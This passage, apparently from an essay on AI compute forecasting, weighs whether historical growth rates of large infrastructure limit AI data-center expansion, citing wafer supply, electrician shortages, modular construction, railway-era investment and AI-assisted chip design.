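One argument for treating past rates as a ceiling is that large physical systems have seldom grown faster than 1.4× or 1.5× a year for long. Another is that an AI data center depends on several industries at once, so the slowest supplier eventually limits how fast capacity can grow. Packaging lines can double in a year, but they are no use without memory, wafers and power.

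In his work on the supply chain, Dean expected a shortage of wafers to slow growth in chip production to about 1.25× a year after 2027. Multiplying by 1.35× for better chips gives 1.7× a year, the same as the slowest case in the first table. The close match is partly luck, because Kramer and Haigh's rule comes from oil and nuclear power and Dean's estimate from chip factories. But it does mean that 1.26× a year is a realistic rate for the physical plant of AI, and not merely an analogy with energy.

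The supply of workers could also limit growth. Patel and Dean report that more than 5,000 people were building a 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas. At that ratio, building 100 gigawatts at once would take about 417,000 people. Data centers need a lot of electricians, and the United States has only 800,000, compared with 8 million construction workers.

The argument against this ceiling is that AI has already passed it. AI's physical plant has been growing about 1.9× a year, much faster than solar power and long-distance fiber grew. Past rates also mostly reflect weak demand, whereas AI companies want more chips than they can get.

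Companies may also be able to build data centers differently. Patel and Dean compare today's construction to assembling a car in a driveway, with parts arriving from around the world and mechanics taking months to put them together. Factories could instead ship complete computing halls with the racks, cooling and power equipment already installed, which would require fewer workers at the site. Investment may not have reached its limit either. Aschenbrenner notes that private investment in British railways from 1841 to 1850 totaled about 40% of one year's GDP.

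AI could also help build its own hardware, which no railroad or power plant could do. Dean expected AI companies to use AI to design specialized chips in 2027, but thought this would raise the efficiency of the average new chip only slightly, to 2.4 times that of an H100 instead of 2.2 times. That seems reasonable for the first few years, because even if better designs arrive quickly, people still have to polish the mirrors for lithography machines and build the fabs.

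AI capacity can clearly grow faster in 2027 than past infrastructure did, since it is already doing so and many of the chips for that year are on order. Past rates become much more relevant from about 2028, when AI companies will have taken most of the supplies they can from other industries. Even then, 1.26× and 1.39× are better treated as typical outcomes than as limits, because suppliers with firm orders have repeatedly built more than they planned.

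Even modest growth rates would produce an enormous industry if they lasted. In Patel and Dean's explosive scenario, one company adds a gigawatt of computing every week by 2036, and AI worldwide uses twice as much electricity as the United States produces now. To get there from 20 gigawatts at the start of 2026, physical plant would have to grow about 1.45× a year, only slightly faster than solar power grew between 2000 and 2017.
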